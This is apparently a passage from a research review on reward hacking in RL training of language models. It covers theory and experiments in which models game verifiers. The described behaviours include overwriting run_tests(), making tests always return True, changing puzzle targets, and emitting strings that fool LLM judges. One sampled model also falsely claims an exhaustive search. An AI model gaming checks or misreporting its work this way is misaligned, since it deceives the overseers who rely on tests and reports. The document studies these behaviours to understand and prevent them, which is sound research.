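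$$\sup_k |K_{ik} - K_{jk}| \le \epsilon\,\sup_{a,b}|K_{ab}|$$

Two responses belong to the same strategy if they have exactly the same neighbours. Grouping responses by similarity alone could put two very different ones together, because a chain of similar responses can connect them.

The concentration theorem covers GRPO and its variants DAPO and GSPO, and it assumes that accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$, one strategy holds at least $1-\zeta$ of the probability on a given prompt after a short initial period and keeps that share until about step $1/\eta$. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\zeta$ and $\delta$ are small tolerances. Because the theorem treats each prompt separately, it allows an honest strategy to win on one prompt and an exploit on another.

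The theorem's proof makes the strong assumption that the advantages, the dot products and the mix of responses within each strategy stay constant during the initial period. Under these assumptions, honest attempts can't get better at the task, although they did in Wong and colleagues' runs.

Huang and colleagues also argue in their proof that two strategies have zero probability of tying exactly, because a strategy's average advantage varies continuously. This argument fails when both strategies always pass a pass-or-fail verifier, which is the case where saturation can leave a mixture. The verifier gives every accepted response the same reward, so by the paper's formula for GRPO, the two strategies have exactly the same expected advantage.

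A more serious problem is that two parts of the proof seem to disagree about how fast the policy changes. To show that one strategy takes over quickly, the proof uses a relative change in probability of order $\eta L^2$ per step, where $L$ is the length of a response in tokens. It later uses a change of order $\eta$ to bound how far the policy can move over the same period. With the paper's learning rate of one in a million and responses of 1,000 tokens, the first estimate is about 1 and the second is one in a million. If the second estimate is right, every response keeps almost exactly its original probability during the period when one strategy is supposed to take over.

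Huang and colleagues think this conflict is why accuracy eventually collapses, because concentration removes more variety than the model can lose while staying accurate. However, the bound on the policy's movement doesn't depend on accuracy, so the conflict looks like an inconsistency between the estimates. The theorem is better read as a plausible account of concentration than as a proof that coexistence is impossible.

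Their result on penalties rests on firmer mathematics, once one accepts fixed rewards for each strategy. It uses the same exponential formula as above. If a strategy has a starting probability $\nu$ and leads the next best by a reward gap $\Delta$, it ends up with at least $1-\epsilon$ of the probability whenever

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} \ge \ln\frac{(1-\nu)(1-\epsilon)}{\nu\,\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share left to all the other strategies. For the exploit that starts at 1 to 400 with a gap of 0.6, the penalty fails to keep honest attempts above 1% once $\beta$ is below about 0.057. Huang and colleagues prove a similar limit for penalties based on the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. With the same numbers, their bound guarantees a takeover if $\beta$ is below about 0.009. These results show that a fixed penalty can be too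 weak, but they do not rule out that a stronger one could preserve a mixture.

The experiments offer some support for concentration. With GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO plus a KL or JS penalty, accuracy often rose and then dropped abruptly late in training. Huang and colleagues tracked an index of how closely the gradients of a group's responses align, which rose before accuracy fell, but they didn't count strategies throughout these runs. The multiple-choice science benchmark GPQA was an exception, which they attribute to its having only four possible answers, so a model can lose variety without losing accuracy. A takeover by a reliable exploit might also cause no visible drop, because the verifier would keep accepting the responses.

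The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with four solution methods per problem and adds a term that slows whichever method is growing fastest. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 43.3% for GRPO with or without a KL penalty. Using the prompts without the balancing term also gave 43.3%, so the gain seems to depend on the balancing. After training, ten responses to a problem about a geometric sequence split 30% to 70% between two methods, which is direct evidence of coexistence, but only on a single problem. The balancing term acts on responses counted as correct, so with a faulty verifier it could preserve an exploit as readily as an honest method.

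## Controlled experiments with planted, harmless exploits

The theory predicts how fast a rare strategy should grow, but this is hard to test with natural exploits because researchers have to recognise every exploit and estimate a starting frequency that may be close to zero. Some researchers therefore plant a harmless stand-in, such as an arbitrary word or name, that a program can count exactly.

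### A hidden bonus for one word

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the hosted reinforcement learning company Prime Intellect, reports a series of such experiments with Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. In most runs, the model had to write a short text on a topic such as the benefits of exercise while following a list of rules. One prompt had nine rules, including exactly five sentences, no commas, and the word "energy" at least twice.

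A program checked the rules and computed a visible score $V$ between 0 and 1. A hidden score $H$ was 1 if the text contained a chosen word, usually "silver", and 0 otherwise. Training used a weighted sum of the two:

$$R = (1-w)\,V + w\,H$$

The prompt never mentioned the bonus. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step.

An exploit by definition replaces an honest solution, but a text can include the bonus word and still follow every rule, and such a text earns the most reward. The experiments therefore measure how quickly a rewarded behavior spreads, and provide only indirect evidence on how exploits displace honest work.

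### Starting frequency and speed

To study rarity, Prime Intellect dropped the rules, asked for a story about an ancient forest, and rewarded a different word in each run. The table gives the *onset*, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contained the word. The last two columns give the onsets that the replicator equation and the plain gradient predict, with each law's time unit set so that its predicted onset for "midnight" matches the observed one.

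| Word | Starting frequency | Observed onset | Replicator equation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 | 165 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 83 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 56 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 4 |

A sixth word, "whisper", already appeared in 84% of stories before training.

The replicator equation fits only the two most common words in the table. It predicts an onset at step 28 for "Tuesday", but the word had reached only 47.7% at step 100. The plain gradient overestimates the effect of rarity. It predicts a 39-fold difference between "forgotten" and "Tuesday", but the observed difference was just over ninefold. GRPO in the limit of large groups comes closer, predicting an eightfold difference, but on the same scale it predicts an onset at step 58 for "Tuesday".

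Prime Intellect describes the relationship as log-linear above a starting frequency of about 1%, with three to five fewer steps for each doubling, and as flatter below that. The log-linear part is based on only two words, since "whisper" started above 50%. Below 1%, the relationship looks steeper, if anything, since "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long.

The irregular pattern among the rarest words may be noise. Prime Intellect reports one onset per word, without error bars or the number of seeds, so each figure probably comes from a single run. The starting frequencies are also uncertain. They match 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 stories out of 640, which suggests that the figure for "Tuesday" comes from one story. A single hit is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. Repeating the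 runs would be cheap, at $0.64 and about half an hour each.

The words also differ in how well they fit the story. Rewarding "copper" changed little else, because a copper key or copper-coloured leaves belong in a forest tale. Rewarding "Tuesday" produced a different kind of story, in which "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and the share containing "seven" rose by 12. An update that favours "Tuesday" has to change much more of the text, which could slow learning at any starting frequency. *SimHack* (2026) also finds that a policy's initial rate of hacking doesn't by itself determine the onset.

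Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no safe rarity threshold" for hacks. The theory supports this for infinitely long training, but a rare enough behaviour may never appear in the 12,800 rollouts of a 100-step run.

### Repeated runs with answers that fool a judge

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides better evidence on starting frequency. The experiment planted answers that fool an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a mathematical answer matches the reference. Some judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The untrained policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such strings, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by these strings. Each of fourteen patterns made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the percentages rotated across three seeds.

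They then trained with GRPO for 300 steps of 256 rollouts, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Unlike the word "silver", these strings replace the answer. Nobody designed the judges to accept the strings, so the flaws are real, and only the strings' starting frequency is artificial.

For each pattern, Lyu and colleagues computed its *exposure*, the number of rewarded responses it should earn per step at the start:

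$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{starting frequency} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

In 12 of the 36 main runs, wrong but accepted responses of one kind rose by at least five percentage points, the threshold for counting exploitation as established. The pattern with the highest exposure reached this threshold first in all 12 runs, while the pattern the judge accepted most often was first in only six. The time to reach the threshold was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with half the exposure took about twice as long.

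The plain gradient behaves this way when a strategy is rare. So does GRPO in this setting, because the judges already accepted about a fifth of all responses and a rare exploit hardly changes the standard deviation of the rewards. A predictor that uses the logarithm of the starting frequency, as in the replicator equation, had a somewhat weaker rank correlation with the waiting times (0.73 against 0.84 in absolute value). However, the 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models.

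In six further runs, each starting from its own fine-tuned model, a more frequent pattern competed with one that the judge accepted more often. The pattern with the higher exposure again came first in all six. Exploitation took hold earlier than predicted, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, but within the ranges that Lyu and colleagues had recorded before training.

In four of the six runs, the first pattern to take hold had the lower acceptance rate. In three of these, the better-accepted pattern had replaced it by step 300, following the same course as Mei and colleagues' three-action example. In the fourth, the better-accepted pattern had dropped out of the model's outputs by then, and the first pattern stayed. This run shows how finite sampling can prevent a replacement that exact gradients would guarantee.

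### How the visible task changes the onset

Prime Intellect next changed how the program computed the visible score but kept the same prompts, bonus, and bonus word, "silver."

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Onset for "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Text must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
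| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible score was unreachable, somewhat more slowly when it was already perfect, and most slowly when the model could still improve it. These are again single figures without error bars. In a separate experiment on prompts, a run without added instructions had its onset at step 64. If that run used the same settings as the run that averaged all checks, which had its onset at step 58, chance alone can produce a six-step difference, and the gap between 51 and 58 means little.

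Lyu and colleagues found a different effect of difficulty. They trained on hard problems, which the policy initially solved 17% of the time, and on easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time. Exploitation took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems that started from models with planted strings, and in none of the 12 on easy ones. (The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, although the gap in acceptance rates held within one source.)

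The two results on easy tasks differ because the planted behaviours differ. When every text already earns a perfect visible score, adding "silver" loses no reward and is the only way left to earn more. Answering with a lone brace gives up the reward that a real solution would have earned. On the easy problems the judges accepted 61% to 67% of responses, so a string accepted 60% of the time would have a negative advantage on average. Overwriting a test function is similar to answering with the brace, since a model that relies on it usually forgoes an honest solution. Prime Intellect's advice to avoid tasks that are too easy therefore applies mainly to bonuses that a model can collect while also doing the task.

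### Do the two rewards compete?

Prime Intellect explains its results by "competing gradients". On this account, each update carries a small amount of information, and most of it goes to the visible score when the model can still improve that score. When the visible score is flat, the information is left for the hidden word.

The arithmetic of the advantage doesn't support this in its simplest form. According to Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms*, a page of its software documentation, the default advantage is the reward minus the group's baseline, without division by the standard deviation. With the group mean as the baseline, a rollout's advantage splits into two parts:

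$$A = (1-w)(V - \bar V) + w(H - \bar H)$$

The part that rewards the word is the same whether or not the visible scores vary, so the average push towards "silver" should be equal in all five runs, apart from the effects of shared parameters.

Dividing by the standard deviation would create real competition. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight contains the word and $w$ is 0.2. If all eight visible scores are equal, that rollout's advantage is +2.65. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and that rollout's visible score equals their mean, its advantage falls to +1.28. Prime Intellect doesn't report whether its runs used the default or this division.

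Another possible route is through the trainer's filtering of rollouts. Prime Intellect's *Advanced Configurations* explains that the trainer by default discards rollouts whose advantage is zero, and the company's later documentation describes averaging the loss over the remaining tokens. If the keyword runs worked this way, the trainer would discard every group in which all or none of the rollouts contained the word when the visible score was flat. If only one of the sixteen groups of eight rollouts remained, it would have sixteen times its usual weight in the average. When the visible score was improving, the other groups would stay in the batch and dilute that group's contribution.

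Neither route explains the whole table. When the visible score averaged all checks, it rose more than when it averaged seven, yet the word spread sooner. The visible reward is equally flat whether the score is unreachable or perfect, but the onsets differ by 9 to 13 steps. Competition between the rewards reasonably explains the broad pattern if something in the training setup rescales the updates, but this sweep can't establish that without repeated runs.

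Prime Intellect also tried to block the word "silver" by adding a rule that no word in the text could contain the letter "v". The company reports that the rule instead helped "silver" to spread, but gives no onset for this run. Its explanation is that many common words contain a "v", so the rule capped the visible score and left the hidden bonus as the only way to improve.

The rule may simply have been a weak penalty. If it was one of ten equally weighted rules, breaking it would lower the visible score by a tenth of the maximum, and using "silver" would still raise the total reward whenever $w$ was above about 9%. A text that had already broken the rule with "have" or "every" would lose nothing more by adding "silver". A weak penalty would explain why the rule failed to stop the word, but not why the word would spread faster.

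Telling the model in the prompt not to write about metals or metallic colours also backfired, bringing the onset forward to step 41, from 64 with no added instruction. When the prompt instead gave permission to optimise for any scoring pattern, the onset came at step 51. In the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, the prohibition brought the onset forward from step 66 to 53, but with permission "silver" didn't take over within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely. Sampling from the untrained model with each prompt would test this directly, but the company doesn't report how often the word appears in such samples.

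### The peak in variance

In every run where "silver" took over, the within-group variance of the hidden score peaked within two steps of the onset, when between 34% and 58% of texts contained the word. Over roughly 20 steps, the word had gone from almost never appearing to appearing in about half of all texts. The variance then fell back to zero.

The timing of the peak follows almost entirely from the definition. A score that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half, and the onset is the point where half the texts contain the word. The peak therefore can't give early warning, but it does suggest how the word spread, because it means that the model was still writing texts with and without "silver" for the same prompt. If the model had adopted the word one topic at a time, half the groups could have contained it in every text and the other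 half in none, and the variance within groups would have been zero.

### Alice and Bob

In the keyword experiments, a model can earn the bonus and do the task together. Barzdukas and colleagues instead gave a model two mutually exclusive strategies. They used multiple-choice science questions and put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each one. The questions under the two labels were the same.

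They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, another small model, on 1,500 example answers. Half began with "I am Alice", answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. The other half began with "I am Bob" and did the reverse. Afterwards, the model chose each name with a probability of about 0.5. They then trained it with GRPO on questions labelled A, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no reward for the choice of name.

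The probability of "Alice" rose to about 1 and that of "Bob" fell to about 0. Accuracy on the rewarded questions went up, and accuracy on the others went to zero. Three other models gave the same result. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs.

| Model | Accuracy on A, before and after | Accuracy on B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
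| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |

Training Gemma 3 1B on the B questions instead made Bob the winner and took accuracy on A to zero.

If training changes only the choice of name, doubling the probability of "Alice" should double accuracy on A. For Gemma 3 1B, accuracy rose by only slightly more than half. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their measurement, in which the model always wrote its most likely next token. This magnifies small preferences, because a model that slightly favors "Alice" on a question will always answer it as Alice. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy doubled as expected, from about 30% to 60%.

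A variant without labels gives even clearer evidence. Here Alice answered science questions and Bob answered reading-comprehension questions, and Barzdukas and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on the reading questions. Before training, the model got 34.3% of the reading questions right when it answered as Bob, but only 17.2% overall. After training, it got 34.3% of them right overall, and its accuracy on the science questions fell from 36.5% to zero. Choosing Bob more often could therefore account for the whole gain on the reading questions.

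The effect also appeared when the losing strategy was to give the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 65%, and accuracy on B fell to 15%. Accuracy on B didn't fall to zero because the model sometimes got the shifted answer wrong and gave the correct one by accident.

Another variant, with three seeds, replaced the names with the language of the model's reasoning. English reasoning led to correct answers on A and Chinese reasoning to correct answers on B. After training on B, the share of Chinese reasoning on B questions rose from 42% to 97%, and accuracy from 38% to 87%. On A, where Chinese reasoning ended in a refusal, accuracy fell from 55% to 11%.

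This variant included a KL penalty of strength 0.04. On B, Chinese reasoning succeeded 88% of the time before training and English reasoning at most 2%. At the optimum under the penalty, this gap of 0.86 multiplies the odds of Chinese reasoning by $e^{0.86/0.04}$, or about two billion, so the penalty was too weak to preserve the mixture.

These experiments isolate selection between strategies unusually well, because the model already knows both strategies and the reward does not depend on the strategy's name. But the setup is artificial, since the two strategies start out equally common and the losing one is designed to earn almost no reward. We can therefore learn little from the results about a rare exploit or about honest attempts that improve during training. Neither strategy is an exploit, because only correct answers earn reward.

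Barzdukas and colleagues did test rarer winning strategies. In one experiment with five seeds, they installed twenty strategies, each of which answered questions under three of six labels and refused the rest. Training on labels A, D and F selected the only strategy that answered all three, although nine others answered two of them. The selected strategy's probability rose to about 1, accuracy on A, D and F reached about 60%, and accuracy on the other three labels fell to zero.

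In a final experiment, the fine-tuning examples mixed three strategies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024 (80% of examples), 2025 (15%) or 2026 (5%) and refused later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 rewards the last two strategies equally. Under the replicator equation, their ratio would stay at three to one, so the strategy that stops at 2025 could reach at most 75%. It reached 81%. This is weak evidence for the amplification that Barzdukas and colleagues prove for the plain gradient, because fine-tuning may not have reproduced the ratio exactly and the measurement exaggerates small leads.

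The tie did not eliminate the rarer strategy. When training moved to questions from 2026, which the model could answer only by using that strategy, the strategy's share rose from at most 19% to 96%.

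## Coding experiments that count honest solutions and exploits side by side

In the experiments with planted exploits, the researchers chose in advance which behaviours would compete. On coding tasks, models can find their own exploits and honest solutions take skill, so the results are more informative about ordinary training, but honest solutions and exploits must be counted more carefully.

### What a usable curve needs

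Honest solutions and exploits both earn reward, so researchers need a second check of correctness that does not affect the reward. For this check in the LeetCode environment, Wong and colleagues run the original test suite separately on each program.

The second check can itself be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* collected 2,821 programs that passed the few original tests of simple Python problems but failed a much larger set of extra tests. An audit confirmed only about 48% of them as wrong, so relying on the extra tests alone could have doubled the apparent number of errors.

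An exploit rate alone also doesn't show whether exploits are replacing failures or honest solutions. Suppose exploits rise from zero to 40% of rollouts. If correct responses stay at 40%, the exploits have replaced failures and the model solves as many problems as before, but if correct responses fall from 40% to zero, the exploits have replaced honest solutions. Researchers therefore need to plot separate counts over training for correct responses, exploits, failures, and mixed responses that both solve the problem and tamper with the tests.

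A single run is unreliable when an exploit is rare. On Wong and colleagues' easier problem set, the model began hacking in six of ten unmonitored runs, so a researcher who did only one run could have reported either outcome.

### From 0.09% to 93%

Wong and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B in an earlier version of the LeetCode environment, which they described in December 2025. They used three seeds and 200 steps of 256 rollouts. The baseline runs used none of the penalties or filters they tested elsewhere.

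Before training, the model overwrote the tests, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. In every run, exploits outnumbered correct responses after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, 79% of responses to test problems were exploits and another 14% were correct programs that also overwrote the tests, so 93% interfered with the tests.

At a rate of 0.09%, about one early step in five would contain at least one attempt, and 80 steps would contain about 18 attempts, so the model didn't need 80 steps to find the exploit. Most of the delay was probably the time the exploit took to grow from a very low rate, which fits the long flat stretch that the plain gradient predicts for a rare strategy.

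The 0.09% is a rough figure. It would match one response out of 1,130 (113 test problems with ten samples each), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.5%. At 0.002%, most runs would contain no attempt at the exploit in the first 80 steps. Since every run found the exploit on a similar schedule, the true rate was probably well above 0.002%.

The first attempts may not have been deliberate. Programmers often write small test functions, and one that happens to be named run_tests() replaces the real tests. Several of Qwen3-4B's replacements look like such functions, including some that print test values or check only the examples in the problem.

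The research group EleutherAI found a similar pattern in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, while fine-tuning it on examples of exploits. At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits came with reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, this was true of 17% of 192 exploits. The training was supervised, so the result is only indirect evidence about how exploits begin in reinforcement learning.

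Wong and colleagues also checked whether the model misunderstood the evaluation function. When the prompt made clear that the function should raise an error for wrong answers, exploits still emerged but reached only about 21%. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that misunderstanding may account for part of the 79%.

### Overwriting the tests while still solving the problem

The two-strategy model used so far treats an overwrite as an alternative to an honest attempt. The mixed responses show that these are really two separate choices. A model can try to solve the problem or not, and it can overwrite the tests or not. If an honest attempt works with probability $s$ and an overwrite always works, the average rewards for passing are:

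| | Leaves the tests alone | Overwrites the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem | $s$ | 1 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | 1 |

A model that always tries gains $1-s$ by adding an overwrite, or 0.65 at the 35% solve rate from Wong and colleagues' later runs. The two-strategy model gives the same number, so it should still predict the spread of overwriting reasonably well.

It is less useful for predicting what happens to the model's ability to write honest solutions. Once the model overwrites the tests in nearly every response, working and broken programs earn the same reward, so training no longer directly favors either.

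The final counts are consistent with this explanation. Of the 93 responses that overwrote the tests, 14 (15%) contained a correct program, while the untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems. The trained model was therefore solving problems about as often as before, while also overwriting the tests.

In some runs, mixed responses later became less common and pure exploits more common. The plain gradient predicts such a shift, because it favours the more common of two equally rewarded behaviours as long as some responses still fail. Side effects of shared parameters could also cause the shift.

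The share of accepted responses that were exploits depends on how mixed responses are counted. If they count as correct, the share was between 79% and 85%, depending on how many of the remaining 7% passed. If they count as exploits, as they do in *SimHack* when the replacement function is harmful, the share was at least 93%.

### A game with an exact answer

The *Countdown-Code* experiments use an arithmetic game in which it is easy to check whether an answer is actually correct. For example, the model must reach 57 using each of the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 exactly once. One solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

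The model receives two files. One holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and the other holds the test. The model returns both files, so besides filling in the slot, it can change the target or rewrite the test.

The *proxy reward* is 1 if the returned test passes, and the *true reward* is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. Training uses only the proxy reward and a basic formatting reward. A response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is an exploit, so the gap between the two average rewards is essentially the exploit rate. Responses that solve the problem and also rewrite the test have no separate category and count as correct, so the curves can understate how often a model tampers with the test.

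The researchers first trained eight open-weight Qwen and Llama models, with roughly three to eight billion parameters, using GRPO without any fine-tuning on the game. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit, while the other six got better at the game itself.

This result suggests that training does not always lead to exploits. Qwen3-4B, which turned to exploits in every unmonitored run on the standard LeetCode problems, was among the six models that stayed honest on these puzzles, so the environment explains at least part of the difference. One possible reason is that models can learn to solve the puzzles fairly quickly, which reduces the advantage of cheating.

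### A few exploits among the demonstrations

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before starting reinforcement learning. To imitate this, the researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it was stuck, for example by making the test always return True, so about 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or roughly 190, were exploits.

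The researchers fine-tuned the six honest models on these examples and then ran the same reinforcement learning. The models started with exploit rates close to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, exploits peaked at 80% to 90% of responses during training. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B remained near zero.

A control run shows that the exploits among the examples caused the change, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers removed these exploits before fine-tuning, the exploit rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78.

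A small share of exploits can have this effect because GRPO samples so many responses. If a model reproduced the proportions in its training examples, about 9% of groups of eight rollouts would contain an exploit. On a puzzle the model couldn't solve, that exploit would be the only response with a positive advantage.

The researchers attribute the differences between models partly to size, since the smaller ones started hacking later. But they trained the larger models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, and the smaller ones in full, so size and training method changed together. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports the opposite trend in vision-language models, with the hacking rate falling from 42.6% at two billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion, though another model judged what counted as a hack.

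### Changing only the share of exploits

Another test kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied how many were exploits. The table shows the approximate exploit rate three small models reached during reinforcement learning.

| Model | 5% of examples are exploits | 10% or 20% are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

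In all three models, exploits took hold later when they made up only 5% of the examples. For Llama 3.2 3B, the starting share of exploits affected only how quickly they took hold, as the basic theory predicts when an exploit earns more reward than honest solutions. For the two Qwen models, it also affected the level at which exploits settled.

These lower plateaus have several possible explanations. The runs may have ended before exploits finished spreading. Honest solutions and exploits together may have left so few failures that the mix of the two stopped changing. Or the models may have used different strategies on different problems. A low failure rate at the plateau would favour either of the last two explanations over the first.

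The share of exploits seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. The smaller set also had far fewer honest demonstrations, so weaker skill at the game could explain part of the difference.

The Qwen2.5-3B results also support this. Without fine-tuning, the model ended with exploits in about 60% of responses, but after fine-tuning on a set with 5% exploits, it levelled off at 19%. The 1,900 honest examples apparently reduced exploiting more than the 100 exploit examples increased it. This would make sense if exploits offer less advantage to a model that solves more puzzles. However, these comparisons rest on single curves, and the LeetCode experiments show how much results can differ between seeds.

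### Replacing failures or replacing solutions

In the models that learned to exploit, the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward levelled off or fell. The true reward levelled off as exploits became more common in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had no fine-tuning, and fell in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on demonstrations that included exploits.

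In the final evaluation, 96% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses were exploits, so it can have solved at most 4% of the problems. The same model reached a true reward of about 0.78 after training on clean demonstrations.

Two sample responses to the puzzle with target 57 suggest how the courses differ. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct tried three sums that all missed the target, then changed the target to 175, the result of its last sum. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote that an exhaustive search of simple combinations had failed, left the expression empty and made the test always return True. The puzzle has a short solution, so the search can't have been exhaustive.

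Both responses present cheating as a last resort. The two-strategy model leaves out this third strategy, in which a policy solves what it can and cheats on the rest. If the cheat is reliable, this policy passes every time and gets the same reward as one that always cheats. The verifier's reward then doesn't favor either policy, and honest solutions persist only if the model keeps making a serious attempt before cheating.

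There is some evidence that the smaller model divided the puzzles, solving some and cheating on others. Its exploit rate was 60.0% when the researchers sampled its responses at random and 60.7% when it always chose its most likely next token. If it had been choosing at random between solving and cheating on each puzzle, always taking the most likely token should have pushed the rate towards 0% or 100%. The researchers interpret the stable rate as a sign of more varied output. It fits a division between puzzles at least as well, though only exploit rates for individual puzzles could settle this. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching from random sampling to the most likely token raised the rate from 85.0% to 96.3%.

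The two models also learned different exploits. Every exploit by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target, while almost every exploit by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test, as in its demonstrations. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that the first exploit a model learns is the one that initially earns the most reward. Rewriting the test is more reliable, since changing the target still requires correct arithmetic, but a model is unlikely to learn to rewrite the test if it rarely does so.

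### The same divergence in rule induction

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that training took a similar course outside ordinary programming. Their model reads facts about trains and their cars, and labels showing which trains go east. It must then write a logical rule that explains the labels. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car.

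The verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right label to each train in the problem, so a model can pass by listing the answers, such as "train0 goes east". To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars and check the same output again. A real rule still passes, but a list of answers fails because it uses the old names.

Two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model were trained for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. In the run with the ordinary verifier, the training reward and the hidden reward rose together until about step 250. The hidden reward then levelled off while the training reward kept rising, and it finished about 3.5 points higher. If every accepted answer earned the full 10, exploits would make up 35% of responses.

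In the second run, the verifier renamed the objects, and the gap stayed near zero. With only one run of each kind, the exact timing means little, but the contrast makes it very likely that the loophole caused the divergence. The levelling off is harder to interpret, because exploits may have stopped the model from learning better rules, or the model may already have been close to its limit on the honest task.

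Helff and colleagues also tested finished models and concluded that such shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Their results don't show that RLVR is enough to produce shortcuts, since OLMo 3 32B was trained with it and produced none on 1,000 problems. OLMo 3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training, produced 13. This is consistent with a rare behaviour that takes a long time to grow, although the difference is small.

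### When exploits fail to spread

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI tried to produce exploits through reinforcement learning and largely failed. The test environment has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem includes a hint from which a model could work out the exploit, and a secure verifier provides the hidden check.

The group mainly trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and tried giving the models a second attempt with feedback. The models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one example run, the gap between the exploitable and secure verifiers grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of that gap came from honest programs with bugs that weak tests missed.

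EleutherAI suspects that a tendency to cheat on one problem doesn't readily carry over to others in Qwen3 models. In a separate experiment, the group fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 new ones. When asked to cheat, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of the new exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20B used them in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5%.

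The model family can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the tests in every unmonitored run on the standard LeetCode problems. A likelier explanation is how widely each exploit works. An empty run_tests() function passes every LeetCode problem, whereas each exploitable verifier in EleutherAI's environment accepts only one kind of exploit. If the 26 kinds were equally common, any one of them would earn a reward on about 4% of problems. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, training suppressed a wrong answer that worked on few problems.

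A later EleutherAI model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), supports this explanation. EleutherAI trained Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 synthetic documents on reward hacking, including roughly 3,000 that described the exploits in this environment, and then restored its ability to chat and write code. When prompted to use exploits, the new model did so in 2.1% of responses, compared with 0.9% for the original. It also solved fewer problems honestly, at 7.9% compared with 15.3%.

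Most of the exploits the model produced without being asked were of three kinds. When EleutherAI trained it with GRPO on sets with many problems that elicited those exploits, they took over almost completely within tens of steps, but they didn't take over on sets with few such problems. The starting model was the same, so the mix of problems determined whether the exploits spread. The documents may also have helped them spread by making exploits more common and honest solutions rarer.

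Ordinary gaps in a test suite are an even narrower kind of loophole. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of wrong programs that pass weak tests didn't grow over 400 steps, or in a continuation to 800. In the most common category of error, all 55 wrong programs were different. Training had no single trick to reinforce, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes.

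## Experiments that change how well honest work or the exploit pays

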